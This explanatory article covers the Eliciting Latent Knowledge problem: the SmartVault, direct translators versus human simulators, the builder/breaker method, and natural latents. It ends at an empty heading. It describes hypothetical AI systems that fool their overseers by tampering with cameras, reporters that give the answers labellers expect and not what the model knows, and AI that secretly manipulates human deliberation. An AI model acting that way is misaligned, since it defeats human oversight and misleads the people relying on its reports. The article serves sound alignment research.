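# Defining a truthful reporter of what an AI model knows

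## The predictor, the reporter and the problem of definition

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things its users cannot check. The name and the standard example come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe.

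The problem starts with models trained to predict, which can build up information nobody asked for because it improves their predictions. Christiano, in a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the example of a video model that may work out the positions and velocities of objects in order to forecast the next frame. The 2021 report never specified whose ignorance the word "latent" refers to, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call knowledge latent when it concerns something the questioner cannot observe. The model may be unable to observe it either, and have to infer the answer. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and LiDAR (laser ranging) data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's software but cannot interpret the laser points, so the software may have a much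 better estimate of an object's distance.

To extract such information, developers can add a reporter, a function that takes the model's internal state and a question and returns an answer in human language. It is hard to define what makes a reporter truthful.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system runs them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches for an action sequence whose forecast footage rates well, and the vault executes it.

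The planner selects for good footage, not for the diamond's safety, and stopping the thief is only one way to get such footage. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a crude alternative, in which someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A plan that ends with the photograph in place rates just as well as one that ends with the diamond in place, and a planner that searches widely enough may find a plan that uses the photograph without a thief's help.

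Christiano and colleagues think that adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, is sensible but unsatisfying. This approach may fail once plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner in an arms race with the owner's own security system. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the predictor, which correctly forecast that the screen would show an undisturbed diamond after a long and strange sequence of actions. It could hardly have done so without accounting, somewhere in its computation, for whatever was going to fool the camera. If the owner could ask it whether the footage shows what is really in the room, an answer of "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learned how the trick worked.

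### Two Bayes nets

We need some picture of how the predictor works internally to say anything precise about what it "takes account of". As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that it reasons with a Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as "there is a fire" or "the alarm sounds". Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node carries a rule that gives the probability of its values once the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) are fixed. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, gives the formula that ties the pieces together:

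P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Together, the local rules determine the probability of every complete state of affairs. Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest.

The section *Belief Networks* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives an example in which a fire or someone tampering with the equipment can set off an alarm. The alarm makes people leave the building, and an observer called Sam, who is not fully reliable, reports whether they are leaving. Fire also tends to produce smoke. Before any evidence, the probability of tampering is 2% and that of fire is 1%. Sam's report that people are leaving raises the probability of tampering to 39.9% and that of fire to about 23%. If there is also smoke, the probability of fire rises to 96.4% and that of tampering falls to 2.8%, because the fire now explains the report.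 If Sam reports people leaving but there is no smoke, the probability of tampering rises to 50.1%. Indirect evidence can therefore raise or lower the probability that a belief network assigns to something nobody has seen.

The SmartVault predictor's net has a node for the footage so far, one for the action sequence, and one for the footage to come. It can have any number of other nodes between them, some as high-level as "the diamond is in the room" and some as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the first two nodes, infers a joint distribution over the rest, and outputs the part about future footage. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will interfere with the camera, the joint distribution must somehow reflect that interference.

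The people who label the training data have their own net. They watch the whole video, including the part after the actions, look at the action sequence, infer the values of their nodes, and use the relevant ones to answer questions. Their nodes need not match the predictor's. A person may have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate node for what is at each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between two such models of the world.

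Real predictors are neural networks, and nobody expects to find a tidy Bayes net inside one. Pearl contrasts the two, describing a Bayes net as a model of the environment and counting neural networks among models of the reasoning process. Christiano and colleagues accept that any trained model will reason in a messier way, with many heuristics and shortcuts. But they argue that a predictor could work like a Bayes net, at least in part, and that a good method of training reporters should not fail if it does. If anything, they expect messier reasoning to make an honest reporter harder to train.

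### One training set, many reporters

In the 2021 report, the reporter is a second "head", or extra output, on the predictor. It shares all the computation used to work out what is going on, but answers questions instead of generating video. In the baseline training strategy, which most people would try first, developers train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly.

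For the SmartVault, developers could let a weak AI operate the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways obvious on the video. It is reasonable to hope that the baseline will work, because the predictor already understands the scene, and putting that understanding into words looks like the most natural way to get the answers right.

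However, a training set only constrains a reporter on the cases it contains. Some of the alternatives that fit equally well are contrived, like a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues set these aside because ordinary regularization (a training penalty that favours some reporters over others that fit the data equally well) would probably rule them out. A more serious problem is a rival that is just as natural as the intended reporter. The intended reporter, which they call the direct translator, maps the predictor's inferred state of the world into human concepts and answers from that. The rival, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from the footage and actions alone. The two agree on every question the person gets right, so they have identical loss on those questions, and it is not obvious which of them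 training will find. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake.

The same problem arises outside the vault example. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data do not settle whether the model has learned to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under several levels of oversight, still uses the same pair of reporters to introduce the ELK problem.

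The problem therefore needs a definition as well as a training method. Both reporters are trained to answer correctly, and both give answers that people judge to be true, as long as people can judge. A definition based on human judgment is therefore too weak. To separate the two reporters, a definition has to refer to something other than their record on checkable questions, such as how the reporter arrives at its answers or how those answers relate to what is going on inside the predictor. The predictor may also be wrong. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the predictor treats as most likely. A definition that required answers to match the facts would be too strict, because no reporter can do better than the predictor's information allows.

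Christiano and colleagues do not supply the definition. They list "defining honesty" among the problems they are not working on, and they doubt that anyone will state the problem formally before someone solves it. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Almost five years later, Friedl and colleagues still complain that the field has no precise account of its goal.

### Builder and breaker

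In place of a definition the 2021 report has a procedure. Christiano had described it earlier that year in *My research methodology* as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. (One of the stories there is an ancestor of the SmartVault, with a planner that quietly acquires influence and uses it to feed its cameras a pleasing fiction.) The 2021 report turns this into a game for two players. A round goes as follows:

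1. The builder proposes a training strategy, for instance the baseline.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail, such as a predictor and a human who reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario makes no sense, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

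If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker's scenario does not have to be likely, but it must be internally consistent. For example, Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, then noticed that this is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of the scene. But a version with a partly simplified simulation brought the problem back.

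A single coherent failure is enough to eliminate a strategy, which is a very demanding standard. Christiano and colleagues want methods that keep working however capable models become, because they fear that a method suited to human-level systems could fail soon after models pass that level, leaving little time to replace it. They also find it quicker to test an idea against a simple imaginary case than to build it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public with a prize contest. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It sorts about 90% of the submissions into families and gives a counterexample to each family.

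A commenter on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objects that the builder/breaker method pushes researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. The commenter argues that if developers reward a pre-trained network for approaching a diamond, whether it comes to value diamonds or good feedback is partly an empirical question, and a breaker's story might lead people to give up on this simple approach before anyone has checked. Demski replies that the builder can answer with just this sort of argument, including arguments about probability, and suspects that the problem is how people apply the method.

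The objection is stronger against training strategies than against definitions. An engineer may reasonably accept a method that fails only in far-fetched circumstances. But a definition of truthful reporting is wrong if it counts a reporter as truthful in any coherent case, however rare, where the reporter plainly misleads. Philosophers have long tested definitions this way, and Demski remarks that the game is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy.

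### What counts as a counterexample

To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues divide this requirement into three conditions.

*The model understands the question.* A model meets this condition if it can predict how people would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions that clarify the terms. For example, a model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

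*The answer is unambiguously wrong.* The question should be about something concrete and easy to understand, and the situation should be a central example of it.

When a model knows that its reporter's answer is wrong, the typical sign is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event that the reporter says did not happen.

A case in which the vault swaps the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three conditions if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because of the fake and the reporter says that the real one is still there. If the predictor did not know about the swap, the same answer would be an honest mistake, and the breaker would have to find another counterexample. The third condition depends heavily on the word "knows", for which Christiano and colleagues offer only informal criteria. They think these criteria are enough for now, because the verdict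 is clear in the counterexamples found so far.

The second condition restricts the inquiry to "narrow" elicitation. Narrow questions already mean something to the person asking, and their answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. For example, stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is a central case of robbery. Proposals are not judged on what their reporters would say about borderline cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

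The questioner needs to know why things look normal, and this often has a clear answer even when it is unclear which label applies. Suppose someone secretly removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. A predictor that represents the world as constantly changing fields may have no node for "the same chair". Even so, it would be unambiguously wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If the culprit instead replaces the chair piece by piece, it is debatable whether it is still the same chair, but that explanation is still false.

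The reporter may also leave out much of what happened. Imagine that tiny machines in Bob's brain affect his behaviour. If Alice asks him for a random number and the machines make him more likely to say 7, the reporter may attribute his choice to chance, since a person would have no better explanation anyway. But if she asks for the capital of France, and the machines have taken over the part of his brain that would have recalled it, the reporter would be wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

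Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers have a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are really safe, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. Whether people are alive and well would become a borderline question only after something had already gone badly wrong.

The restriction depends on the questioner's concepts being reasonably sound. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and who question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the word picks out a pattern with a real cause. If the guests were poisoned, they would like it to say that miasma was not the cause. But they would not accept either case as a counterexample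 to a proposal, because the idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

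## Direct translation from the model's state

The direct translator is the most obvious candidate for a truthful reporter. Christiano expressed the idea in symbols in 2021, before the ELK report appeared.

### Two world models and a map

Christiano starts with a person's world model, W = (S, P, Ω, O), which has four parts:

- S is the set of possible histories. Each history is a whole course of events, such as a collection of solid objects and the way they move over time.
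- P is a probability distribution over those histories. It covers both how the world is likely to start out and how it is likely to develop, so histories that roughly obey Newton's laws get most of the probability.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a rule that gives the observation each history would produce.

A function called Answer connects this model to ordinary language. It takes a question and a probability distribution over S, and returns an answer. For example, if the question is whether there is a cat in the room, and most of the probability lies on histories in which a cat walked out a minute ago, Answer would return something like "not any more, probably".

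The predictor has its own world model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It shares Ω with the person's model because both deal with the same videos, but everything else can differ. The person sees countable objects, while the predictor may represent only small parts that drift together and separate. It may also sort plants into kinds that do not include "tree".

Answer works on distributions over S, so it cannot take the predictor's beliefs as they stand. Christiano therefore supposes that there is a correspondence map, c, which sends each history in S′ to the matching history in S. The direct translator's answer to a question q, given an observation ω, is then:

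IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. The predictor rules out every history s′ that would have produced an observation other than ω. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining histories so that they add up to 1.
2. The map c carries this distribution over to S. The probability of a history s is the total probability of all the histories s′ that c sends to it.
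3. Answer takes the translated distribution and returns the reply to q.

The reporter takes all its beliefs from the predictor and all its concepts from the person. If P′ is wrong about the vault, the reporter passes the mistake on, so the definition requires it to be honest but not necessarily correct. A human simulator would instead do the inference with P and O, and would not use c. A trained reporter does not need to contain c as a separate component, as long as it gives the same answers as the whole formula.

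### Finding the diamond

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the map with the diamond's location. The person has a single variable for it, while the predictor has one for every position (x, y, z). To translate, the reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the person's options ("inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country") covers that position, and sets the person's variable to that option.

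Suppose the forecast footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the predictor assigns only 2% probability to histories where the diamond is really there. It assigns 5% to other places in the vault, 90% to a fleeing robber's pack, and 3% to places abroad. After translation, the person's variable has a 7% chance of being "inside the SmartVault", 90% of being "inside a robber's pack" and 3% of being "out of the country". If someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the reporter answers that it probably is not, despite the footage.

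Even this function is less simple than it looks, because translating one concept can depend on translating several others. To determine whether the diamond is in a robber's pack, c first has to locate the pack, which moves around and so doesn't correspond to any fixed list of coordinates. If the predictor records only which atoms are at each position, c also has to identify a diamond from its atoms.

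Christiano and colleagues also give an example precise enough to program. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, where a simple rule about neighbouring cells determines each step. The predictor knows the rule and has a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The people in this world see only how many cells are live in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally, and use the catch-all labels "active" and "stable" for patterns that confuse them.

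Each familiar object is an exact pattern of cells, so here c amounts to a dictionary from objects to patterns. To find the probability that an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the grid histories that have its pattern there and then. It is hard to dispute that this translation is correct. Christiano and colleagues rely on such cases because they can tell that a training method has failed without having to argue about what c should be.

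### Does the map exist, and is there only one?

Outside toy worlds, it is much less clear that c exists. Christiano's formal version assumes that the person's model is rich enough for an intended map to make sense. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do or explain why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. The direct translator would combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the person's model. This is a reasonable picture, but both correspondences are themselves undefined.

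Another problem is that more than one map can meet the obvious requirement that translation leave the observations unchanged, so that O(c(s′)) = O′(s′) for every history s′. In Christiano's example, the predictor has a history REAL′, in which there is a cat in the room, and a history FAKE′, in which someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The person's model has matching histories, REAL and FAKE. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, but another map could send both to REAL. If the video is the same in all four histories, both maps meet the requirement, but only the intended one would reveal the hacking.

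A definition that relies on c therefore needs a further condition to pick out the right map. Christiano considered requiring that c also respect changes to the scene, such as turning the camera slightly to the left.

### Clean and messy mismatches

How hard it is to find c depends on how the two models differ. In an ontology mismatch, the predictor's basic categories are different from the person's. Christiano and colleagues call the task of working out how the two sets of categories correspond "ontology identification".

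The standard examples of a mismatch between human and AI concepts come from physics. People might describe the world in terms of solid bodies and fluids while the AI represents it in terms of atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues like these examples because they are simple, but do not expect such a deep mismatch in physics to occur. If one did, they think it would be an unusually easy case, because scientists could trace how the new structures give rise to the old ones.

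The predictor's concepts can also be coarser than the person's. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. One of its histories might fit many histories of individual people. A map that returns a single history in S would have to choose among them arbitrarily, so in this case c should probably return a probability distribution instead.

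Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which neither model is a more detailed version of the other. The predictor might mix its beliefs about objects with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that has no levels. Their example in 2021 was large language models, in which researchers recognized some of the internal structure but not most of it. They thought these models might use mostly human concepts that nobody had yet identified, or that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation.

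Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, are more hopeful about how far concepts converge. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies had not already singled out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success merging separate networks, which suggests that the networks represent things similarly. This is good evidence that c exists for many everyday concepts, but weaker evidence about the cases that matter most for ELK, where a predictor foresees something because it has concepts that people lack.

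### Hard cases for the map

The earlier borderline cases of the replaced chair and the miasma suggest that, when there is no exact match, c should match things by the part they play in explaining what people see, more than by what they are made of. In the person's model, the chair looks the same a minute later because it is the same chair, so c should count it as the same only when its ordinary persistence explains the likeness. Similarly, c can translate a virus as miasma, but it can't translate a poisoner that way, because a poisoner produces the same pattern of illness only by coincidence.

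This rule does not settle every case. In one of Christiano's examples, Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill. The map has to send this history to something in the person's model, but neither "sick" nor "not sick" describes it well. Ideally, the AI would convey some of the nuance. Christiano does not think safety requires this, but the example makes him wonder whether a fixed map into the person's model is the right goal.

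The strawberry is a harder case. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, they would ask the reporter how the object got there rather than whether it is a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. The AI could have tampered with any of these, perhaps by building a plant with the right DNA, and it may be debatable whether that is a real strawberry plant. But if the reporter keeps tracing the causes back, it eventually reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was clearly a strawberry plant.

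The manufactured strawberry has no such history. In the person's terms, the best explanation may be that its atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened. Either explanation shows that the strawberry did not come from a plant. The map can therefore be vague about what counts as a strawberry, as long as it is reliable about causes.

### What translation leaves out

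The translation loses anything that has no counterpart in S. If the predictor's model includes bacteria and the person's does not, c gives the same output for histories that differ only in their bacteria. The person's model can still represent that Alice is sick, but the course of her illness will seem random. If the model also lacked the concept of sickness, even her coughing might seem random.

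One objection to the whole definition is that a faithful translation may still mislead. Christiano considers a plan in which an AI builds tiny machines of a kind unknown to people. The early part of the translated history shows humans in control, but in reality the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are deciding what happens next. If people ask whether they are in control, a direct translator that follows its definition exactly may still answer yes. Its answer may be even worse if they ask whether they are free to think things through for themselves, since the machines might be influencing their thoughts.

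Christiano at first expected this problem to be severe, but later came to think it is probably manageable as long as nothing else goes wrong first. One reason is that people who stay safe and can trust their own deliberation will eventually learn about the machines and can then decide what to do.

To spoil that deliberation, the machines would have to affect something that people do have concepts for. Suppose the machines slightly bias brain events that people regard as random, so that humanity ends up wanting to make paperclips. Each event still looks random, but an AI that understands the bias expects the events to together produce a preference for paperclips. Its translated beliefs would then give that outcome far more probability than P does, and people could in principle notice the difference.

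A critic might reply that the AI could know about the machines without knowing what they will do, perhaps because it looks only a few weeks ahead while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano answers that if an AI is causing this harm, or can prevent it, it must be reasoning about the long-term effects at least in the abstract. People need that reasoning in a form they can understand. The same applies if the tiny computers do the reasoning, since the AI must then either simulate them or have some general idea of what they will conclude.

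These replies depend heavily on the AI having the relevant knowledge in a form that someone can extract. Christiano and colleagues later accept that narrow elicitation cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works in ways people do not understand. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, after a series of steps that never look wrong, the person decides to devote their time to making paperclips.

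Their proposed remedy is to compare the viewer's judgment with the judgments the viewer would have reached after seeing other advertisements, which does not require the reporter to spot the manipulation. Beforehand, the viewer would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others. If nearly all the versions of the viewer who saw the others think a world full of paperclips would be bad, the one who disagrees should carry little weight. Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess, and they are unsure whether an AI could answer all the "what if" questions it requires. If it works, direct translation can remain the definition of a truthful reporter, but truthful reports will not be enough to protect people from manipulation.

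### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers had worried about translating between world models for a decade before ELK, mostly in connection with an AI's goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what an agent should do when it replaces the model in which its programmers defined its goal. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

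De Blanc's solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent's utility function U scores how desirable each old state is, so the agent can score a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U. Unlike c, φ can return a probability distribution over several old states. De Blanc looks for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate back. The two maps should also preserve what the agent's sensors would show.

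De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as four squares, then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square about evenly between the two inner squares of the old model. This preserved the agent's goal, because only the right-hand end got a utility of 1. It lost some information, though, since translating the middle square into the old model and back gives only about a 28% chance of returning to the middle.

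De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models. Christiano and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it favours translations that hide sensor tampering. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that state X looks to people like state Y. The method does best by translating X as Y, because this reproduces exactly what people would expect to happen.

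In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) approaches the problem through human values. People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is really happy, and not about the raw data that reach their eyes. These inferred things are latent variables in their world models. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which is best. The person ranks worlds low if their pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that people prefer killings that stay out of the news. It has learned to raise the person's estimate of how good the world is, but the person wanted the world itself to be better.

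To avoid this, the AI would have to know what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to each of the person's latent variables. Wentworth points out that some of them correspond to nothing, since a person may care about the happiness of ghosts. "Tree" is more promising, because it refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different world model could discover that pattern.

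Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, though ghosts are easier to handle for a reporter than for an agent that has to make them happy. As long as the person's model includes some histories without ghosts, c can map everything to those histories, and the reporter can say that there are no ghosts. The reporter faces a real difficulty only if every history in the person's model has ghosts.

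### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell later proved a result about when such a correspondence is certain to exist. They imagine two agents who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once its value is known, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever latent variable the second agent uses.

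The first agent's variable must also satisfy a condition called redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone is enough to determine it and so is X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the detailed state of a distant chunk.

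When the result is applied to a reporter, the person is the first agent and the predictor is the second. Suppose the person's variable is a natural latent, and fix the value of the predictor's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but the person's variable can still be worked out from either one. The value worked out from X₁ always equals the value worked out from X₂, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. The person's variable therefore has a single value for each value of the predictor's variable, so it is a function of the predictor's variable. That function is one piece of c.

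The converse also holds. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so the predictor could use either one as its latent variable. If the person's variable must be a function of every latent variable the predictor might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

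This is the kind of argument for the existence of c that the 2021 work lacked, but it covers only some concepts, because many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The theorem also does not provide a way to find the function inside a neural network, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that someone still has to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The redundancy condition creates a further difficulty for ELK. If X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of video, a natural latent is something that can be learned from either stretch alone, so a person watching could work it out without a reporter. Whether the camera has been hacked can't be worked out this way. X₁ and X₂ could instead be two parts of the room that the camera does not show truthfully, but then the person and the predictor would first have to agree on what those variables are and how likely their values are, which already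 requires part of c.

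## Simulating a human's answer

The human simulator draws its conclusions from the person's world model, W = (S, P, Ω, O), and not from the predictor's. Christiano writes its answer to a question q, given an observation ω, in the same notation as before:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The inference works as it does for the direct translator, but with the person's S, P and O in place of the predictor's. The formula describes how an idealized labeller would reason after watching the footage, without the mistakes real labellers make in weighing the evidence.

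Neither P′ nor c appears in the formula. The reporter still needs the predictor, but only to supply ω, since nobody can film the future. Christiano describes the result as an indirect map from the predictor's histories to the person's:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

To translate a history s′, the simulator works out what the camera would show in s′ and discards everything else. It then predicts what a person would infer from the video. Its output is a probability distribution over the histories in S that would look the same on camera, weighted by how likely the person finds each one. Christiano and colleagues describe the human simulator as filling in the person's Bayes net with what the person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, whereas the direct translator fills it in with what the person should believe.

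In the Game of Life example, the simulator computes the block totals for each grid history and infers objects from them as a person would. It never checks whether the cells form an object's exact pattern, so any arrangement with the same totals gets the same answer.

### A real cat and a hacked camera

In Christiano's cat example, the intended map c distinguishes REAL′, the real cat, from FAKE′, the hacked camera. The indirect map c* uses only the video, so it has to give the same output for both. Strictly speaking, that output is a distribution over REAL and FAKE. But a person who sees an ordinary video of a cat puts nearly all the probability on REAL, so Christiano treats c* as mapping both histories to REAL.

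The indirect map also makes sudden jumps. In some histories very close to FAKE′, the hack leaves a small visible glitch. The intended map sends FAKE′ and these neighbours to similar places, because the camera has been hacked in all of them. The indirect map sends FAKE′ to REAL but the neighbours to somewhere near FAKE, so a small glitch completely changes the resulting description of the room. Christiano hoped to use these jumps to detect the simulator, but could not find a way to define closeness between the predictor's histories without relying on c*.

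Suppose the footage shows a cat, and the only possible explanations are a real cat and a hacked camera in an empty room. The predictor assigns a 97% probability to the hacked camera, while a person who sees the footage assigns it 0.1%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Reporter | Probability of a real cat | Probability of a hacked camera | Reply to "Is there a cat in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|
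| Direct translator | 3% | 97% | "Probably not." |
| Human simulator | 99.9% | 0.1% | "Yes, almost certainly." |

The two models can differ this much even though both allow for corrupted observations. The predictor may model in detail how the hack works. If the person doesn't know the method, their model treats the hack as random noise, which hardly ever produces a convincing cat. The simulator's answer is a sensible inference from what the person knows, but it doesn't use the predictor's much better information.

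If the footage is still to come, the simulator has to average over the predictor's forecasts. Suppose the predictor gives 90% to the clean video of a cat and 10% to a video in which the hacker's picture flickers. For the clean video, the probabilities are the same as before. If the picture flickers, the predictor is certain that there is no cat, while a person would still give the cat 20%. The two reporters then give these probabilities of a real cat:

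- Direct translator: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0% = 2.7%
- Human simulator: 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 91.9%

The predictor's knowledge of the hack affects the simulator's answer only through the chance that the hack will be visible. A planner that relied on the simulator could raise the answer from 91.9% to 99.9% by choosing actions that stop the flicker, without making it any more likely that a cat is in the room. Christiano adds that tampered sensors can show better security than anyone could achieve in reality, so footage from a tampered camera may rate higher than any real protection could.

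### Why the labels favour the simulator

The training labels are answers people gave after watching videos, so a good enough simulator reproduces their mistakes along with their correct answers. This gives it an advantage over the direct translator only if the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Random mistakes favour neither reporter, because neither can predict them.

For example, suppose labellers count the chairs in a room and consistently miss any chair that is mostly hidden behind another. If this affects 0.1% of a million labels, the direct translator is marked wrong on 1,000 answers, while a simulator that has learned the habit is marked wrong on none of them. The translator has no offsetting advantage on other examples, because no label records a fact that the labeller did not believe. Collecting more labels of the same kind widens the gap. Christiano points out that, with a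 large enough dataset, even a small advantage in fitting the data will outweigh any built-in preference the training method has for the translator. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this claim, in which every sufficiently capable agent becomes a simulator of the evaluator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes.

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes a similar argument about teaching an AI a goal. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry there. The developers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the label is the last step in a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and judgment to the button. A concept that refers to a later step in the chain also takes the earlier steps into account, since real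 strawberries usually cause button presses, whereas a concept that refers only to the strawberry cannot account for any of the later steps.

Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains this label, but "whatever causes someone to press the button" does. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, the best classifier of the labels will always take into account the person who produces them. The problem may not appear until the AI understands people well enough to model the labeller. Letting the AI test its ideas makes the problem worse, because if it makes a plastic strawberry that fools the person, the person presses the button and confirms the wrong concept.

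Forbidding the AI to use a model of the labeller may not help either, because the AI might instead learn a very complicated property of the object that amounts to a hidden model of what fools the labeller. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the problem looked solvable, perhaps with regularizers that keep all inference about the labeller in one part of the AI's model.

HumanAnswer explains the scarf no better than the direct translator does, because the person never believed it was a strawberry. A reporter that predicts the button press would fit the data better than either. Christiano also points out that HumanAnswer spreads its probability over every history that fits the footage, so if people's scoring of answers penalizes uncertainty, the direct translator could do better because its estimates are more definite. But no reporter can score higher than one that works out which answer people will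 rate most highly, and Christiano thinks such a reporter would be about as simple as HumanAnswer. Changing the scoring can therefore defeat one kind of simulator but leave another that is just as bad.

### Two ways to model the labeller

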